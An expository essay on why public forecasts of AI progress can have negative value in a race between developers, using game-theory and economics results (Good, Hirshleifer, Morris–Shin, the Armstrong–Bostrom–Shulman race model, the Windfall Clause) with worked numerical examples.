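# When better forecasts make an AI race worse: the negative value of information in competitive AI development

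## How information can hurt when others react to it

The value of information to a party is the party's expected welfare with the information minus its expected welfare without it, both judged before anyone knows what the information contains. This value is never negative for one person deciding alone if the information is free, but it can be negative for rivals who respond to one another, sometimes for all of them.

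This contrast applies to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments compete to build the most capable systems and can gain ground by skimping on safety. Forecasters publish estimates of when particular capabilities will arrive. These estimates help people prepare, but they may also lead every competitor to conclude that the prize is close enough to justify rushing. Which effect is larger depends on how the competitors react, so it helps to begin with a decision-maker who has no competitors.

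### One laboratory with no rivals

Suppose a single laboratory must choose between two ways of developing a powerful AI system, Careful and Rush. The prize is either Near or Far, and the laboratory thinks the two are equally likely. Careful is worth 6 in both cases. Rush is worth 9 if the prize is Near but only 1 if it is Far, because the laboratory would have cut corners for nothing. Without more information, the laboratory expects 5 from Rush (half of 9 plus half of 1), so it chooses Careful and gets 6.

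Now someone offers the laboratory a free and perfectly reliable forecast. The laboratory will rush if the forecast is Near and take care if it is Far, which gives it 9 half the time and 6 the other half, or 7.5 on average. The forecast is worth 1.5. A forecast that is only 80% reliable is worth less, because rushing after a forecast of Near yields an average of 7.4, and the average over both possible forecasts is 6.7. At 60% reliability, rushing yields an average of 5.8 even after a forecast of Near, less than the 6 from taking care, so the laboratory stays careful whatever the forecast, and the forecast is worth nothing. Its value cannot be negative, because the laboratory can ignore it.

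The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note of 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence to one that rests on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof step by step. For each act j and each possible result k of an observation, let f(j, k) be the payoff of act j in every state of the world, weighted by the probability that the state holds and the observation comes out as k, and summed over the states. Someone who looks first can pick the best act separately for each result. Someone who does not look must pick one act to cover all the results. Good's theorem then comes down to an inequality that holds for any numbers whatever:

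Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

In the laboratory's case, Rush contributes 4.5 under Near and 0.5 under Far, while Careful contributes 3 under each. Choosing the better act for each result gives 4.5 + 3 = 7.5, while choosing one act for both results gives at most 6. Such totals are equal only when the same act is best for every result.

Good was not the first to see this. Skyrms writes in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s. Torsell finds a close forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

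David Blackwell's theorem of 1953 extends the idea from having information to having better information. One source is a "garbling" of another if adding noise to the other's reports could produce its own. The four-in-five forecast is a garbling of the perfect one because reversing the perfect forecast at random one time in five produces it. Blackwell showed, for problems with finitely many states and signals, that one source is at least as good as a second for every lone decision-maker, whatever the payoffs, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, give the intuition that more information cannot hurt such a person because, again, he can ignore it.

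All this assumes, as Skyrms spells out, that the decision-maker expects to revise his beliefs properly and then choose the best act, and that the observation itself leaves the world unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a breach of the last condition with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. Competition also breaches this condition, because rivals are part of the world. When one party investigates nature, its competitors may change what they do, which *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* counts among the main differences between competitive and other decisions. Applying Good's result in practice therefore assumes that nobody else behaves differently because of the information.

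### Two laboratories

Laboratory A now has a rival, laboratory B, with the same choice. Each entry below shows A's payoff and then B's. The case in which only B rushes mirrors the middle row.

| Choices | Prize near | Prize far |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A rushes, B is careful | 9, 1 | 1, 6 |
| Both rush | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

When the prize is near, one of the two laboratories can take most of it by rushing alone. But if both rush, neither gains a lead and both give up their safety work. When the prize is far off, rushing only hurts the laboratory that does it.

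With no forecast, and even odds on Near and Far, each laboratory does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, care yields 6 and rushing yields 5. If the rival rushes, care yields 3.5 and rushing yields 1.5. Both laboratories are therefore careful, and each gets 6.

Suppose both laboratories then see a free, perfectly reliable public forecast. If it is Far, nothing changes. If it is Near, each laboratory does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 9 instead of 6 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival rushes. Both therefore rush, and each gets 2. Averaged over the two cases, each laboratory now gets 4, a third less than it got in ignorance, even though both used the forecast sensibly. Unlike the lone laboratory, neither can avoid the loss by ignoring the forecast, because a laboratory that stays careful throughout while its rival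 acts on the forecast averages 3.5 instead of 4.

If only A has the forecast, A rushes when the prize is near and B stays careful, which is still B's best choice even if B knows that A has the forecast. On average, A gets 7.5 and B gets 3.5.

| Who has the forecast | A's average | B's average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A only | 7.5 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Here the private value of information (its value to one party) differs from its social value (its value to all parties together). When A gets the forecast first, A gains 1.5 and B loses 2.5. When B then gets it too, B gains 0.5 and A loses 3.5. Each acquisition benefits the laboratory that makes it but reduces the combined payoff. Acquiring forecasts is thus a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by taking a certain step whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither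 took it. The two laboratories would sign an enforceable agreement not to commission the forecast, but without one, each would commission it.

The payoffs are invented, and whether the forecast helps or hurts depends on the laboratories' initial beliefs. Suppose both are already 90% sure that the prize is near. Without a forecast, they rush and expect 1.9 each. A perfect public forecast raises that average to 2.4, because they get 2 nine times in ten and 6 the tenth time, when they learn that there is nothing to race for. If p is the probability they initially give to Near, the forecast lowers each laboratory's expected payoff by 4p when p is below 5/8 and raises it by 5(1 − p) when p is above 5/6. (In between, it is stable for one laboratory to rush while the other holds back, and the forecast affects them differently.) The forecast therefore does harm when uncertainty was keeping the laboratories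 careful, but it can help when they are already racing.

Making a forecast more precise can also do harm. Starting again from even odds, a public forecast that is right less than 62.5% of the time does no harm, because both laboratories stay careful. Once it is right more than about 83% of the time, a forecast of Near leads both to rush, and each loses about 2 on average. By contrast, Blackwell's theorem implies that a lone decision-maker can expect to do at least as well with a more precise forecast.

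### Who knows, and what they know

Information is private if only one party has it, and public if every party has it and knows the others do. It is common knowledge if every party knows it, every party knows that every party knows it, and so on without end. Information usually becomes common knowledge when someone announces it with everyone present.

These distinctions hardly matter with a perfect forecast of Near, since rushing is best whatever the rival knows, but they matter a good deal when the forecast gives, say, a 70% chance of Near. Rushing then has a higher expected value than being careful if the rival is careful (6.6 versus 6), but a lower one if the rival rushes (1.7 versus 2.5). Secrecy doesn't prevent harm if both laboratories have such a forecast. If each obtains it secretly and assumes the other is uninformed, both rush and expect 1.7. If each knew that the other had it too,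 both would see that rushing is a mistake when the other also rushes.

The effect of information also depends on what it is about. The forecast in the game is about distance, meaning how far away the prize is. Information about standing concerns who is ahead and by how much. It has no role between two identical laboratories, but in the AI race model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the risk of disaster is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Information about conduct concerns what a rival is doing, such as whether it has slowed down or kept an agreement. If each laboratory could see the other's choice at once and match it, neither could collect the 9 for rushing alone, and the choice under Near would be between 6 and 2. Information about danger concerns how likely the technology is to cause a disaster that hurts everyone,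 and bad news about this lowers the payoff to rushing. A single announcement can carry several kinds of information. When a developer publishes test results for a new model, its rivals learn something about distance and standing, but perhaps not much about danger.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information may do harm or help someone to do it. An exaggerated forecast is false, so it isn't an information hazard, although it can be worse than a true one, because laboratories that both rush towards a prize that is in fact far away get 1 each. Calling a forecast an information hazard is also a weaker claim than saying that it has negative value. Bostrom catalogues the ways in which truths can harm but deliberately leaves open how the harms compare with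 the benefits, so a forecast can be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing.

### What holds for games in general

Information can also hurt players in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell a card game in which two players guess in turn whether a card is red or black, the second having heard the first. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to name the opposite colour, so each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2 each. Seeing the card makes them worse off because it leads them to the same guess, not because it tempts either to break a promise. Economists call a related loss the Hirshleifer effect, in which news arrives before people have insured each other against what it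 reveals.

A player's own knowledge can also hurt that player. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that, in games that favor moving first, the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. Bostrom gives the example of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can gain an advantage by wearing a blindfold, because an opponent who sees it knows that the driver cannot swerve in time and so has a strong reason to give way.

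Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that such examples compare the Nash equilibria of two different games. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice.) Neyman places both situations inside one larger game and shows that if only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium. The objection seems right, and it helps explain the driver's loss: he loses his advantage because his opponent knows he can see. But it does not show that public forecasts are harmless, because a published forecast informs every player. In the two-laboratory game, each laboratory's own access to the forecast always helps it, by 1.5 or by 0.5, and the whole loss comes from its rival's access.

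Whoever holds the information therefore has power over the game. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study an outsider, the "maven", who knows something relevant to the players and decides what to tell them. They ask which outcomes the maven can bring about as the game's only equilibrium. In the two-laboratory game, an outside forecaster can bring about payoffs of 6 each by staying silent, 4 each by publishing, or 7.5 and 3.5 by briefing one laboratory privately. The laboratories would together pay up to 4 to prevent publication.

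There is no general rule for whether information helps or hurts when others react to it. In a Cournot duopoly, one of the simplest models of competition, two firms each decide how much to produce, and their total output determines the price. Even in this model, public information can have positive or negative value, and Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) derive conditions for each case in *The value of public information in a Cournot duopoly*. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player's own extra information cannot hurt that player, as Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show for a wide class of such games. Extra information also does no harm in a team whose members all want the same thing. AI developers are between these two extremes, since each wants to win and all of them lose from a disaster.

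The best-known class of games in which more information is never harmful is close to the team case, where all players have the same interests. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) consider games in which, given the information available, one combination of payoffs is the best attainable for every player. That combination is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium under poorer information gives any player more. They also prove a converse, that if the players disagree about which attainable payoffs are best, there is a game with those same payoffs in which some player would rather have less information. The two-laboratory game fails the condition because, under Near, each laboratory gets its highest payoff, 9, when it rushes alone.

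With 5 in place of that 9, the game meets the condition, because mutual care is then best for both laboratories in every state. A public forecast of Near still carries some risk, because it makes mutual rushing an equilibrium as well, which it was not before. A laboratory that expects its rival to rush does better to rush too (2 against 1). The theorem guarantees that informed players can still reach the good outcome, but whether they do depends on what each expects the other to do.

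## Lost insurance and over-weighted public signals: results from economic theory

A public forecast harms the two laboratories by changing what they do. The Hirshleifer effect, in which early news prevents people from insuring against a risk, can do harm even when nobody is able to change what they do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer demonstrated it in a model of people who trade claims to corn.

### The private reward for knowing first

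*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something that everyone will find out in time, such as next year's weather. Discovery is knowledge that stays hidden until someone works to find it, such as whether an alloy with a very high melting point is possible. A forecast of AI progress is mostly foreknowledge, since everyone will eventually see when a capability arrives, while the research behind the capability is discovery. The comparison is imperfect because an AI forecast, unlike a weather forecast, may affect the outcome by changing how hard people work.

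Everyone in Hirshleifer's economy has 100 units of corn now. Next year each person will have 200 units if the year is good, which has a 60% chance, and 80 units if it is bad. People can trade promises of future corn. A promise of one unit if the year is good costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a promise of one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

Suppose one person secretly learns that the year will be good. He sells his 80 units of bad-year corn, which he alone knows to be worthless, for 40 units of present corn, which he uses to buy 133 extra units of good-year corn. If he learns instead that the year will be bad, he makes the opposite trade. Averaged over both kinds of news, the secret raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If he also speculates on the price change when the news becomes public, it rises to 10.88.

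If everyone learns the news at once, they all want to sell the same worthless promises and nobody wants to buy them, so prices jump and each person keeps the corn he started with. Expected utility is 9.54, the same as when nobody had the news. The news has a large private value but no social value, because the informed person's gain came entirely from the people he traded with.

People will therefore spend resources on getting foreknowledge that is useless to the community. Someone who has already placed bets also gains by publicising what they know, because publicity moves prices in their favour. Similarly, an investor who has bought shares in chipmakers because they expect a short AI timeline has a reason to promote that timeline. Differences of opinion make the overspending worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and yields $5 worth of useful knowledge about which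 horse is fastest. If several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse, they will pool their money to hold the race. Economists still disagree about what to do about such incentives. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that proposals for asset markets range from subsidising the acquisition of information to taxing trades based on it, and that little is known about how these policies would affect welfare.

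Foreknowledge benefits society when people can use it to decide what to produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of present corn to grow either 25 units that arrive only in a good year or 24 that arrive only in a bad one. At the original prices everyone grows bad-year corn, because 24 units at 0.5 are worth more than 25 at 0.3. Public news that the year will be good leads everyone to grow good-year corn instead. If only one person knows, he profits most by still growing bad-year corn, which he knows will be worthless, and selling it in advance to people who don't know. A public AI forecast can have the same benefit. If it leads hospitals to secure their computers in time, that gain should be weighed against any harm the forecast does elsewhere.

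### How an early announcement destroys insurance

Public news does harm when it will make some people rich and others poor, which cannot happen in the corn example because the people there are identical.

Suppose two companies are developing the same technology, and one of them will end up owning all the proceeds, 100 units, with an even chance for each. Both are risk-averse, and x units give either company a utility of √x, so the first 25 units are worth as much as the next 75. If the companies sign a binding contract to split the proceeds equally, each gets 50 units for certain and a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

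If a reliable announcement reveals the winner before the companies sign, the winner has no reason to share. The winner gets a utility of 10 and the loser gets 0, so before the announcement each company expects 5. The proceeds are still 100 units, but each company is as badly off as if it had lost half of its 50-unit share, since √25 is 5. Together they would pay up to 50 units to delay the announcement until they had signed. Hirshleifer likewise concludes that his corn traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider to stay silent until they had traded.

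To make up for the loss, the announcement would have to double the output. With 200 units at stake, the winner's utility is 14.14, and the average over winning and losing returns to 7.07. The required increase depends on how much the companies dislike risk. If the utility of x units is xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, output has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/a − 1). At a = 1/4 the factor is 8. At a = 0.9 an 8% increase is enough, and at a = 1, where the companies don't mind risk, the announcement does them no harm.

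A vaguer announcement does less damage. Suppose it shifts the odds only to 80:20, and the companies can still insure at fair prices. The favourite then trades its chance of winning for a guaranteed 80 units and the other company gets a guaranteed 20, for utilities of 8.94 and 4.47 and an average of 6.71. The average falls to 6.32 at 90:10, and towards 5 as the announcement approaches certainty.

The results above concern information about who is ahead. A forecast of when the technology will arrive can reduce the value of insurance only to the extent that the arrival date affects who wins. It may well have some effect, since today's leader is more likely to win a short race than a long one. Suppose company A wins with a probability of 90% if the prize is near and 50% if it is far, and that near and far are equally likely. Before any forecast, insurance can guarantee A 70 units and B 30. After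 a perfect forecast, the guaranteed shares are 90 and 10 if the prize is near, or 50 and 50 if it is far. The forecast lowers A's expected utility by about 1% and B's by about 7%. The Hirshleifer effect is thus a stronger argument against publishing who is ahead than against publishing when the technology will arrive.

*The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo 2005) credits the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze with first finding that information can have negative value, and Hirshleifer with working the argument out for an economy in which everyone trades. Drèze's text came out in French in 1960. He took a standard measure of the value of information and described cases in which it turns negative, which he called a paradox (Dionne 1987, reviewing Drèze's *Essays on Economic Decisions Under Uncertainty*). Hirshleifer's earliest version seems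 to be a March 1967 working paper, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information*.

### When the loss disappears

The harm depends on timing, because each company still gets its 7.07 if the two sign their contract the day before the announcement. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic that people trade before the news arrives. In that case, if there is no production, they have no reason to want or fear the news.

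Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proves that better information makes everyone worse off if people share risks in competitive markets and the economy has a "representative agent". An economy has one if its total demand for insurance is what a single imaginary owner of all its wealth would demand. This imaginary owner is indifferent to the information, so an analyst who looks only at totals will miss the loss to real people. According to Hatchondo, Schlee's result also typically holds when some people are indifferent to risk, and when total wealth is certain and only its division is in doubt, as with the two companies.

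In an AI race, the total payoff is also uncertain, because the technology may cause a disaster. Two companies cannot insure each other against a disaster that ruins both, so there is little insurance for information about danger to destroy.

Better information can even make insurance easier to arrange. Hatchondo studies traders who each have their own evidence about a risky asset and may therefore disagree too much to share the risk. More precise evidence brings their beliefs together. Something similar could happen between the two companies. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each values going alone at 8 and turns down a contract worth 7.07. An independent evaluation that persuades both that the odds are even makes the contract attractive again. Overconfident rivals may need information about their relative standing before they will insure each other, provided it does not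 reveal the winner.

*The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) examines the effect of public information when people cannot write contracts that depend on who wins, which is often the case. Each person in the model owns some capital of unknown quality. While nobody knows the quality of any piece, owners can sell their capital at a price that reflects the average and buy a little of everyone else's, which removes their risk. The paper calls this market insurance. Once the quality of every piece is public, nobody trades, because using someone else's capital is costly and its price now reflects its true quality. But each owner can respond to the news by working more or less, which is self-insurance. Public information is harmful when people gain little from adjusting their work compared with trading capital. The gain from trading is larger when capital matters more in production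 and when other people's capital costs less to use.

Governments facing a forecast of powerful AI have a similar choice between insuring themselves and trading risk with others. A forecast helps a country insure itself, for instance by protecting its power grid or retraining its workers, but it may also make it harder for a country that expects to fall behind to trade away that risk. Which effect matters more depends on how much a country can do alone and on what others would have promised it without the forecast. Gaballo and Ordoñez cite a related result on social insurance from Golosov and Iovino (2020). A government should reveal all private information about who can find work if it can commit to insuring people, but full disclosure is generally a mistake if it cannot.

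### Genetic tests and interest rates

The best-known practical case is genetic testing. Hatchondo reports a survey by Lerman and colleagues of people whose families carried a mutation in the BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Although the test was free, 57% declined it, and one recorded reason was fear of losing health insurance. Quaid and Morris found similar behaviour among people who could take a free test for Huntington's disease.

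These refusals show that people sometimes turn down free information about themselves and that insurance is part of the reason, but not how large a part. People may also refuse because they fear the result, particularly with Huntington's, which has no cure. The surveys are also decades old. Since then, a 2008 federal law has barred American health insurers from using genetic results to set premiums or refuse cover, though it does not apply to life insurance. Such a ban protects insurance even when patients learn their results, because the price no longer depends on those results. But it creates a different problem if people who know they are at high risk buy more cover than others.

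Testing can also be productive in the sense Hirshleifer allowed for, since a patient who knows the risk may be able to prevent the disease. *Genetic testing with primary prevention and moral hazard* models people who can choose whether to take a test but must show insurers the result. If insurers can see whether someone is making an effort to prevent the disease, people take the test only when that effort is neither very easy nor very burdensome. Someone who would take precautions whatever the result, or would never take them, learns nothing useful from the test and still risks a higher premium.

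Since 1994 the US Federal Reserve has normally announced changes in interest rates on dates it publishes in advance, but in January and April 2001 it cut rates without waiting for the next scheduled meeting. Banerjee and Seccia, whose study Hatchondo describes, found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings and none before the two surprise cuts. If some of the usual trading was insurance, the surprise cuts caught people without it. The evidence doesn't show how much of the trading was insurance, so the welfare loss is a conjecture. Still, the finding suggests that anyone about to release sensitive rankings or forecasts could take the easy precaution of announcing the date in advance, so that others can make their contracts first.

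### Promising to share the gains from AI

Before anyone knows who will win the race, AI developers could insure one another by promising to share the winnings. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Windfall Clause, under which developers commit to donating a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which developers can gain speed by giving up safety.

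In that model, the winner's level of safety, s, is the probability that no disaster occurs. The winner's expected payoff is s and a loser's is (1 − e)s. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a party loses when a rival wins safely, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as much as in a disaster). The clause adds the share of the prize that the winner must donate, τ, and the developers' dislike of seeing the money donated, d, on the same scale as enmity. The winner's payoff becomes (1 − τd)s, and developers behave as if their enmity had shrunk from e to

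e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If the winner must donate everything, this is zero. Nobody then cares who wins, nobody cuts corners, and each developer gets 1 − d with no risk of disaster. Developers should therefore sign this pledge if 1 − d exceeds what they expect from racing without it.

Bova and colleagues' standard case has two developers with an enmity of 0.5, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If both capabilities are public during the race, the paper's formulas give a 23% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each developer. The developers will therefore sign a total pledge as long as d is below about 0.42, which means they can dislike the donations almost as much as they dislike losing to each other and still be better off signing.

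Developers' willingness to sign depends on what they expect to know during the race. Bova and colleagues compare three conditions, in which nobody knows anyone's capability, each developer knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. Developers are least willing to sign when nobody will know any capability, because that race is the safest and the clause adds the least. They are more willing when each will know its own capability, and usually most willing when all capabilities will be public. (When enmity is low enough, private knowledge makes the race more dangerous than public knowledge does, and the order of these two conditions is reversed.) More information makes an uninsured race worse, so expecting it makes developers more willing to sign beforehand.

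Under Bova and colleagues' own conditions, the leader would often do better outside a total pledge once the information arrives. They argue that developers will stay in the agreement, because those who already know their standing can often agree on a clause at least as easily as those who do not. But in the standard case with d at 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under the pledge. Without it, the leader's payoff is its level of safety, which equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader is therefore better off outside the pledge whenever its lead exceeds 0.3, which happens 72% of the time. In most of these cases the leader is so far ahead that it would be fully safe anyway, so the causes lose their donation but nobody is in more danger. In the rest, which make up 16% of all races, safety would fall unless the developers could quickly agree on a weaker pledge. News about standing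 thus damages the pledge much as the announcement destroys the contract between the two companies.

The comparison with insurance has limits. Bova and colleagues make payoffs proportional to the prize, so their developers are indifferent to risk as such and sign because the clause makes the race safer. The loss Hirshleifer describes occurs only when the parties dislike risk. It isn't obvious that AI companies dislike financial risk, because an investor who owns shares in several rivals is already insured against any one of them losing. Governments probably dislike risk more, since they might lose security by coming second that no later gain would replace. But security and power are harder to divide than profits, and Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can split the prize.

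Enforcement is the larger difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a developer with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor has signed, which solves the problem of getting developers to join but doesn't ensure that the winner pays. Developers can also change promises to limit their own gains well before any windfall. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake in the company.

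An announcement can destroy only promises that the parties would otherwise have made and kept. As long as promises to share the gains from AI are weak, the Hirshleifer effect gives little reason to withhold forecasts. It would give a stronger reason if governments found a way to make such promises binding.

### Why people give a public number too much weight

A public forecast's mistakes can also do harm if people rely on the forecast more than its accuracy warrants. They may reasonably do so because everyone else is relying on it too.

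Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model a large number of people who each choose an action, aᵢ. Each wants it to be close to the true state of the world, θ, and also close to what others choose. In the case of AI timelines, θ could be the year in which some capability arrives, and aᵢ the year for which a company plans. The payoff of person i is

uᵢ = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

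where Lᵢ is the average squared distance between i's action and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over the whole population. The number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other. One person's gain from being closer to the crowd is another's loss, so these terms cancel when everyone's payoffs are added up. Society as a whole benefits only if actions are close to the truth.

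Each person sees a public signal, y, and a private signal, xᵢ, and both contain random errors. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error. Call the precision of the public signal α and that of each private signal β. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, people choose

aᵢ = [αy + β(1 − r)xᵢ] / [α + β(1 − r)]

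which gives the public signal more weight than that whenever r is above zero.

This happens because companies have to guess at each other's beliefs. Suppose that a company's own research points to 2034, a well-known public forecast gives 2028, and the two are equally precise. The company's best guess is 2031. But it knows that the other companies have also seen the 2028 forecast, and it doesn't know the results of their private research. Its best guess at their average guess is therefore 2029.5, halfway between its own best guess and the public forecast. Its best guess at what they expect each other to guess is even closer to 2028. If r is 0.75, the company plans for early 2029, almost two years before its own best guess.

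This is sensible for each company, but any error in the public number then affects everyone's plans. The table shows the result for r = 0.75 when each company's private research has a typical error (standard deviation) of 4 years.

| Typical error of the public forecast | Weight people give it | Weight its accuracy deserves | Typical error of their plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | – | – | 4.0 years |
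| 16 years | 20% | 6% | 4.5 years |
| 8 years | 50% | 20% | 4.5 years |
| 4 years | 80% | 50% | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 94% | 80% | 1.9 years |

A poor public forecast leaves these companies with worse plans than no forecast at all, while a good one helps them. From Morris and Shin's formula for expected welfare, a small increase in the precision of the public signal does harm exactly when

α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β.

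This can happen only if r is above one half, which means people care more about matching each other than about being right. More precise private information always helps in this model, and more precise public information always helps if people have no private information.

Two further effects make a prominent number more dangerous. Morris and Shin point out that people who expect to follow the public number have less reason to do their own research, so the private evidence that could correct it may never be produced. An error in the public number also does more harm when the average plan matters, such as how well prepared an industry is as a whole, because independent private errors largely cancel out and a shared error doesn't. Australia's official statisticians acted on a similar concern when they moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly ones was unsettling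 financial markets.

### How often the condition holds

Lars Svensson replied in the *American Economic Review* in 2006 that Morris and Shin's model supports openness, because greater precision does harm only in unusual cases. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of one eighth, at r = 0.75. Greater precision can therefore do harm only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as a private one, which means its typical error is at least 2.8 times as large. Central banks, the subject of the debate, rarely know so much less than their audience. Svensson also showed that a public signal at least as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

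The objection is persuasive when the choice is whether to improve an existing forecast slightly, but less so when it is whether to publish at all. The same welfare formula implies that no public signal is better than a poor one whenever α is below (2r − 1)β. This is not such an extreme condition. At r = 0.75, publication does harm if the public signal is less than half as precise as a private one, which means its typical error is more than 1.4 times as large.

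AI timelines may also fit the harmful case better than central banking does. A central bank usually has at least as much evidence as its audience, whereas AI developers see results from unreleased models that outside forecasters can't see. But developers' estimates may be less accurate than this access suggests, because they have commercial reasons for optimism, and the estimates are hardly independent if researchers at different companies read the same papers and talk to each other. Nobody has measured r for AI developers either. It is presumably high for a company that times its releases by its rivals', and low for a city deciding when to retrain its clerks. The same published forecast could therefore mislead developers and still help the city.

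If everyone expects others to act on one prominent date, that date will influence plans more than the evidence behind it warrants, even if every reader knows how uncertain it is. Publishing the error range helps people judge the forecast correctly, but the companies in the table already know its exact precision and still rely on it too heavily. Several forecasts from separate groups using different evidence would help more, because their errors would partly cancel out and their combined precision would be higher.

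*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, a 2007 *Econometrica* paper by George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan, explains why greater accuracy doesn't solve every problem with public information. One of the two comparisons in its general account is between how much people want to match each other and how much society benefits when they do. In Morris and Shin's model, matching has no social value, so people coordinate too much and give the public signal too much weight. In other settings, such as investments that pay off only if many people make them, coordination is valuable in itself and a public signal can be especially useful.

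The other comparison is between what people would do with full information and what would be best for all of them. With full information, everyone in Morris and Shin's model would choose θ, which is also best for society, so a perfect forecast removes the problem. Gaballo and Ordoñez observe that work in this tradition generally finds public information to be good if it is free and perfect. But the two laboratories do worst when they know for certain that the prize is near. A more accurate forecast corrects the mistakes that Morris and Shin describe, but it can bring rivals closer to a race none of them wants.

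## Models in which developers trade safety for speed

Real developers can cut safety by a little or a lot, whereas the two laboratories in the opening example could only be careful or rush. How much developers cut may depend on where they think they stand in the race. Armstrong and colleagues built their race model to study this choice, first in a 2013 technical report and then in *AI & Society* in 2016. Teams in the model may receive information about where they stand, but not about how far away the finish is.

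### How the race works

Each team has a capability, x, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. The team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The payoffs are those used for the Windfall Clause before any donation: s for the winner and (1 − e)s for a loser, where e is enmity.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that skips every precaution adds 1 to its score. This seldom makes up for a gap in capability when μ is 10, but it is enough to beat any fully cautious team when μ is 0.5.

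With two teams, the equilibrium can be found by working out when a team no longer gains from cutting its safety by a further small amount ε.

Suppose that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both then choose the same s, and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by ε wins a team an extra ε/μ of races. Each of these is worth es to the team, the difference between winning safely (s) and letting an equally safe rival win ((1 − e)s). But in the half of races that the team would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which costs ε/2. The gain and the cost balance at

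s = μ/(2e),

or at full safety if μ is at least 2e. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium a team's safety is proportional to its capability, so write it as bx. The stronger team then always wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability x/μ. Cutting safety by ε lets it beat rivals who are up to ε/(1 − b) more capable, which happens with probability ε/((1 − b)μ), and each such win is worth ebx. The cost is ε times the probability of winning anyway, x/μ. Setting the two equal gives b = 1/(1 + e), so

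s = x/(1 + e),

again up to a maximum of 1. The higher of two random capabilities averages 2μ/3, so the risk of disaster is 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) as long as μ is no more than 1 + e. Above that, the strongest teams are fully safe and the risk falls to (1 + e)²/(3μ²).

If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the teams, Δ, matters. When the leader chooses safety s, the weaker team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Overtaking would therefore pay the weaker team slightly less than s − Δ, while staying behind pays (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses

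s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the closed form that Armstrong and colleagues give simplifies for two teams to a risk of e/μ − e²/(3μ²), provided that μ is at least e.

### Why the order of the risks can change

The table applies these formulas to two races and shows a team's expected payoff in brackets. This payoff is the probability of avoiding disaster multiplied by 1 − e/2, because each team wins half the time.

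| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% (0.50) | 33% (0.33) | 42% (0.29) |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% (0.75) | 56% (0.33) | 42% (0.44) |

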